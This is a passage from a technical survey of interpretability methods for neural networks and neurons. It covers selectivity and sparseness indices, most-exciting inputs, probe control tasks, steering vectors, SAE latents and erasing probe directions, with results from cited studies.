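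Other indices suit stimuli that have no natural order. The *class selectivity index*, which researchers use mainly for image classifiers, is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the average response to the class that drives the unit most and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. For responses that are never negative, it runs from 0 to 1. Differences in strength can produce a high value without any difference in match. If a linear unit matches every class equally well but the photographs of one class have three times the contrast, its average responses might be 3 and 1, and the index is 0.5.

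The *sparseness* of a unit's responses to n stimuli is

S = [1 − (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

The measure is 0 if all responses are equal and 1 if only one stimulus drives the unit. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, used it to test whether narrow tuning is a property of a neuron or of a particular stimulus. They recorded 99 neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. The stimuli were eight silhouettes, such as a camel and a jeep, and intermediate shapes that turned one silhouette into another in small steps.

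Neurons that responded to few of the silhouettes also had narrow tuning along the series of intermediate shapes. A neuron's sparseness along one series correlated with its sparseness along another (0.70), and its highest sparseness along any series correlated with its sparseness on the remaining silhouettes (0.90). The width of a neuron's tuning is therefore partly a general property of the neuron, which a picture of its best stimulus would not show. A high threshold could cause this, since it narrows all of a neuron's tuning curves. Zhivago and Arun found no significant relation between sparseness and a neuron's maximum firing rate, but a high threshold could still be the cause, because neurons also differ in gain.

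In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) measured orientation tuning in vision transformers, a type of image network with no built-in preference for local patterns. They showed each network gratings at 36 orientations, four stripe positions and five stripe widths, and treated SAE latents as the units. For each latent, they combined the responses to the four positions and kept the stripe width that gave the highest selectivity index.

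Choosing the best of five widths would make even random responses look selective. The researchers therefore shuffled the orientation labels many times, chose the best width again after every shuffle, and counted a latent as selective only if its real index exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. About 5% of unselective latents would still pass. The researchers then measured each selective latent's *half-width*, the angle at which its response has fallen halfway from the peak to the baseline.

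Selective latents were most common in the early and middle layers, and training method affected them more than network size did. Half-widths were mostly between 15 and 40 degrees, which is typical of V1. This comparison is limited because Mohan and colleagues subtracted each curve's lowest value before computing the index, so a latent whose response varies smoothly between 9.9 and 10.1 can count as selective. They also used only one contrast, so the study doesn't show whether a strong grating at the wrong orientation would drive the same latents.

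### Most exciting inputs

Instead of choosing stimuli in advance, one can search for the input that produces the largest response. An increasing output curve N doesn't change which stimulus is best, so the answer for a linear-nonlinear unit is the same as for a linear one. With strength fixed at a budget |x| = c, it is

x = c w/|w|,

which is the filter itself, scaled to the permitted length. N does, however, affect how narrowly the unit is tuned.

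To see how much this leaves open, take a unit with |w| = 1 and the response max(0, c cos θ − t), where t is its threshold. The response is half its maximum at the angle where

cos θ = (c + t)/(2c).

At strength c = 4, this angle is 60 degrees for t = 0, 41 degrees for t = 2 and 29 degrees for t = 3, although all three units have the same most exciting input. For the unit with t = 2, doubling the strength to 8 widens the tuning from 41 to 51 degrees without changing that input.

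Units can also have the same most exciting input but differ greatly in their responses to strong mismatched stimuli, as the rectified, normalised and sparse-coding units compared earlier do. Because w is a filter, a picture of the most exciting input can contain parts that only cancel distractors.

Finding the best stimulus for a real neuron requires an experiment. In 2019, Walker, Sinz and colleagues reported a method for this called an inception loop. They showed natural images to mice while recording thousands of neurons in V1, and trained a deep network to predict each neuron's responses. They then adjusted an image to maximize the network's predicted response for a chosen neuron, and showed that image to the same mouse.

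The synthesised images activated their target neurons significantly more than control stimuli did. Many contained complex shapes that differed from the striped patches long thought to be ideal for V1 neurons. Showing the images to the animal is the most valuable step because it tests whether they excite the real neuron or only the model. But the experiment doesn't establish that an image is the best possible one or that the neuron ignores other images.

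Researchers call the same procedure *feature visualisation* when the unit belongs to an artificial network. It needs no model of the unit, so the image certainly excites the unit, but it is not necessarily a reliable guide to how the unit responds to photographs. In 2024, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the method can fail by building networks in which the visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the units' behaviour on natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process visualisations very differently from natural images, which makes failure plausible in networks that nobody has tampered with.

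Visualisations still contain some information. In a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people saw images that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural images probably help more because they show some of the variety in what activates the unit.

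Finding the text that most excites a unit is harder, because words can't be adjusted in small steps. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to take a direction and write a text whose activity in the model under study has a high cosine with that direction. Because the reward is a cosine, it doesn't depend on the length of the activity vector. At least one of eight texts activated the target latent for 89% of 512 SAE latents. For about 30% of the latents, the best text produced a stronger response than any in a sample of 10 million tokens.

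However, these texts were a poor basis for describing the latents. A language model wrote one description of each latent from the synthesised texts and another from ordinary examples, and a second model used each description to identify new texts that activate the latent. It found 38% of them using the descriptions from synthesised texts and 71% using the others, though the former also led to fewer false alarms. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the synthesised texts were too similar because training rewarded only the single best match. Selecting more varied texts did not close the gap. The result fits the formula above, since a search for the peak finds inputs close to it.

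### Strong stimuli that do not match

The last test reverses the search and looks for inputs that drive the unit despite a poor match. For a unit with |w| = 1 and threshold t that reads h directly, an input with a positive match cos θ activates it at any strength above

t / cos θ.

A researcher can compute the vector length that each input without the property would need to reach the threshold t, and compare it with the lengths that the layer produces. With t = 5, an input with a match of 0.1 would need a length of 50, so it cannot cause a false alarm if no vector in the layer is longer than 30. An input with a match of 0.25 needs a length of only 20, so similar inputs with longer vectors are likely to cause false alarms. If the unit reads a normalised vector, the length of h cannot cause false alarms, and the researcher should compare cosines instead.

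The formula covers only units with a flat iso-response surface, so the researcher has to test other units by presenting the stimuli. For images, these can be high-contrast gratings at the wrong orientation or textures with no orientation. For text, they are the inputs that produce the longest vectors among those without the property, including first tokens if the unit will ever receive them. Paiton and colleagues searched systematically for the same error using natural image patches.

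A search that finds no false alarms puts an upper limit on their rate. If none of 300 randomly chosen inputs activates the unit, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That limit may be too high for a rare concept. A rate of 1% among the 99,000 texts not about sailing would mean 990 false alarms, more than the invented unit's 900 correct responses.

### A probe's selectivity

In work on probes, *selectivity* often has a different meaning, which comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. To measure this, they trained the same kind of probe on a *control task* with random labels, and defined

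selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In the real task, a probe had to identify each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word had one random tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which one goes with each word.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore weak evidence that the network stores parts of speech nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate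 on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

Selectivity in this sense describes how much a type of probe can memorise, not which stimuli drive its output. A probe with high selectivity could still respond to any sufficiently strong activity vector, and a probe with low selectivity may have few false alarms on the real task.

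Critics have questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts to make the language model itself produce the labels scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would rank it as the least selective method compared, but a different test in the paper indicated the opposite. This is probably because a network's activity contains the identity of each word, so success with random word labels need not come from the probe.

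A control works best when it targets a shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activity vectors from a model's written reasoning would succeed when inserted into another run. Vectors from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among vectors from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' in all 50 cases, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same design would work for strength if labels were shuffled only among vectors of similar length. The control probe could then use length but not the property, and the real probe's advantage over it would be the part of its performance that length cannot explain.

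## What interventions on a direction can and cannot show

All the tests so far leave the network running as usual and record a unit's responses. An intervention changes a layer's activity and records what the network does next. The most common one is *steering*, which adds a direction d of length one to the activity h:

h′ = h + c d,

where c is the dose. To remove a direction instead, one projects it out:

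h′ = h − (d·h)d.

Suppose that adding an SAE latent's decoder direction makes a language model write about sailing. This doesn't show that the latent responds to sailing. If F(h) is the output that the later layers compute from h, the steered output is F(h + cd). The latent's encoder direction and bias determine which inputs switch it on, but they do not appear in this expression. Replacing the encoder direction with random numbers would give exactly the same steering result. The invented sailing unit from the previous section could therefore steer perfectly and still have its 2,700 false alarms.

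### Good probes and good steering directions

The reverse inference fails as well, because a direction that reads a concept accurately may steer poorly. A probe is a filter, whereas the activity moves along the pattern when the concept changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters with a family of directions proportional to

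(C_W + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the difference of means, C_W is the covariance of the activity within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a filter, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They used each direction both as a probe and for steering, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To stop a direction from winning merely by disturbing the model more, they chose doses that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

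In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction for truthfulness or sentiment was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

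The best layer for probing a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in the multimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probe accuracy peaked at layer 27 and the steering effect peaked at layer 20. So if a probe's direction fails to steer the model at the layer where the probe is most accurate, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

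### Latents that match a feature but do not fire

Researchers often say that an SAE has recovered a feature if some latent's decoder direction has a high cosine similarity with the feature's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this practice in a small artificial network whose features are known exactly. The network had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, with each feature absent from 95% of inputs. It dropped the 10 least important and represented the other 22 well.

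Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. Each of the 22 features was paired with the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with it. Bal then presented 500 inputs containing only that feature, removed the latent's contribution, and computed

specificity = drop in the feature's output / average change in the other features' outputs.

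The median specificity was 169 in the good SAE and zero in the poor one. Across both SAEs, the cosine correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of specificity, so it accounts for about 43% of the variance.

The median was zero because many latents never fired on the feature they matched. This was true of 17 of the poor SAE's 22 pairs, which is why the abstract says that up to 77% of recovered features are "causally inert". But only one of the 17 reached the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of 0.90, so the 77% mostly describes bad matches. When Bal retrained the SAEs with fully reproducible settings, 18 of the poor SAE's pairs met the standard, and 3 of those latents never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 met it and 2 never fired. The correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, so the cosine was less informative in the poor SAE, where an audit is most needed. These rates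 could easily change again, because they come from one training run per SAE and the poor SAE had recovered only about a tenth of the features in the original experiment.

The good SAE's two silent latents had absolute cosines above 0.999 with their features because two features can point in opposite directions along the same axis. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) to the activity and feature B adds (−1, 0). A latent that computes max(0, h₁) and has the decoder direction (1, 0) fires for A and never for B, although its absolute cosine with both is 1. Adding −2 times the decoder direction still produces B at strength 2. In all five such pairs in the retrained SAEs, removing the latent had no effect on the feature it didn't respond to, but steering along the negative of the latent's decoder direction raised that feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others. A signed cosine would have shown that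 these matches were false, since it would have been close to −1.

Evidence from a real language model is still limited. In an SAE on GPT-2 Small, Bal found matching latents for only 7 of 83 concepts, using a cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired.

Cosines between decoder directions also miss many real effects. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed one latent's contribution to a layer's update in Pythia-160M and measured how much a latent in the resulting residual stream changed. They tested 262,735 candidate combinations and counted a change of at least two standard deviations as strong. When the removed and affected latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more, the effect was strong 70% of the time, but these cases made up only 6% of all strong effects. One likely reason is that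 comparing decoders leaves out the affected latent's encoder direction. A partial check on Gemma-3-4B gave broadly similar results, although the cosine identified a much larger share of the strong effects there.

### Removing a probe's direction

Researchers also project out the direction a probe has found for a property while the model runs. If the model's accuracy at a task drops, they conclude that the model needed the property for that task. If accuracy holds, they conclude that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the projection removed the property from the layer.

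In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activity. The experiments used transformers, the architecture of most language models, and recurrent networks such as LSTM and Mamba, all with four layers of 128 dimensions. The networks tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), the result of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For parity in Mamba, for example, accuracy was 0.987 with the original probe and 0.988 with the new one.

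Jiang explains this with an activity vector that contains the same property twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first coordinate. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, y), so y is still present in the second coordinate. A later layer that reads the first coordinate fails, while one that reads the second is unaffected. The change in accuracy therefore shows how much the model relied on the first coordinate, not whether it needed y.

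To remove the property more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly trained a linear probe and projected out its direction, until no probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. The control removed a random subspace of the same dimension. On parity and permutations, projecting out a single direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most about 5%. Erasing the whole subspace removed 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for the random subspaces. The single-direction test had failed to show that the networks depend on these representations because it removed too little of them.

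A large drop in accuracy after erasure doesn't prove that losing the property caused it. In the LSTMs trained on parity, erasing 100 directions removed 97% of the networks' above-chance accuracy, yet new probes could still read the answer with 86% accuracy. The later computation evidently needed those particular directions, which may also carry other information. In one Mamba run, by contrast, erasing 23 directions brought new probes down to about chance, but the network still solved the task, probably because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

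Comparing against random directions matters most when the erased subspace is large. For bracket depth, removing 100 random directions caused losses of 31 to 64%, so Jiang compared the networks after removing 32 directions instead. The transformers lost 83% when the probes' directions were removed and 4% when random ones were. In larger pretrained models, erasure often stopped before the accuracy of new probes fell to chance.

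Removing a single direction may be enough. As explained earlier, projecting out the pattern, which is (1, 1) in Jiang's example, removes the linear trace of a two-valued property such as parity. Repeated refitting removed between 66 and 100 directions on average.

### Steering at several doses

Researchers usually label a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, and often check the label by steering at one dose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared several doses for single latents, groups of latents and random directions. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired most strongly when the model denied having thoughts or emotions. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the disclaimers in 96 answers at each dose.

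| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding the direction lowered the rate of disclaimers, though the rate should have stayed high if the direction simply caused them. At +500, the model also began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength passed a check for repetition and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for broken text had flagged none of the 96. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change reflects what the direction represents and how much is damage from steering.

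A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner evidence. Subtracting its direction at a dose of 200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in the first person plural ("we") from 6% to 100%. Only the first change follows from the label. Of the "we" answers, 89% passed the stricter check. The researchers screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no other coherent case, but most of the doses that changed the model's style also damaged its text. It is therefore unknown how often labels fail in this way.

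When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three of Qwen's latents together, some recipes turned into templates filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all the prompts. To test whether any equally large change would do the same, they tried 50 random directions at a dose that changed the activity's length and direction by about as much. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other groups of three latents, matched for total length, never produced the codes in 360 answers, so the effect depends on the original three. Subtracting any one of those three alone at the same dose left the recipes intact, so testing latents one at a time can miss their combined effect.

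However, the random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A researcher who compared steered text only with unsteered text would have attributed this loss to the latents.

### When steering is unreliable

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours. For each of 250 questions per behaviour, they subtracted the model's activity after an answer without the behaviour from its activity after an answer with it. They averaged these differences to get the steering vector. They then added the vector to the model's activity on 500 other questions and measured how its preference between the two answers changed. The preference moved away from the behaviour on about a third of the questions,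 with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

The more reliable behaviours had higher *directional agreement*, which Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures as the average cosine between the individual differences and s. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0) and have an agreement of 0.98. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same steering vector, but their agreement is only 0.32 because that vector hardly resembles the change for either question. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, as did those whose two groups of activity vectors were better separated along s.

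Dose may explain part of this relation. Braun and colleagues added s at its original length, and differences that disagree partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. If all the differences have length L, then

|s| = L × agreement.

Braun also found that the differences were longer for the more steerable behaviours. Behaviours with low agreement therefore tended to get a smaller push, which would produce a smaller effect. This explains less well why some questions moved the wrong way, because halving a small push halves its effect without changing the sign. The evidence comes from one model and one way of steering, and it concerns whether a single vector can change a behaviour, not which inputs activate a unit.

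### What an intervention adds to a selectivity test

An intervention can show whether later layers use what a unit writes, which one can't learn from the unit's responses alone. For an SAE latent, the most useful intervention is to subtract its own contribution on ordinary inputs:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ,

where zᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. Unlike steering, this depends on what switches the latent on, since nothing changes where zᵢ is zero. If g is the gradient of some output with respect to h, a small contribution changes that output by about −zᵢ(g·dᵢ).

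If the invented sailing unit were such a latent, a researcher could remove its contribution on the 900 texts about sailing and on the 2,700 false alarms. If this lowers the model's scores for sailing words on the 900 texts and changes almost nothing on the 2,700, the false alarms hardly affect the model's behaviour, though they still matter to someone who uses the latent as a detector. If the model's output changes on both sets, the false alarms affect its behaviour too, and the 2,700 texts may show what the label leaves out.

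An effect of steering is convincing only if steering along several random directions of equal length doesn't produce it. Random directions are a fairly easy test because they barely overlap with anything that later layers use. The directions of unrelated latents are a harder test. When a direction is removed, the size of the edit depends on how much the activity varies along it, so the controls should remove a similar amount of activity as well as match in length. In one pretrained model, Jiang found that activity varied no more along a probe direction than along a random one, so the lack of an effect from removing it was uninformative. Claiming that the model doesn't need a property also requires refitting a probe after the removal to check that the property is gone.

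The doses should be both positive and negative, and should include small ones within the range that the latent reaches on ordinary text. A fixed dose can have unequal effects within one text. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activity vectors were on average almost twice as long over the prompt as over the answer, so the same push turned the answer's vectors further. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by making the dose proportional to the vector's length, |h|.
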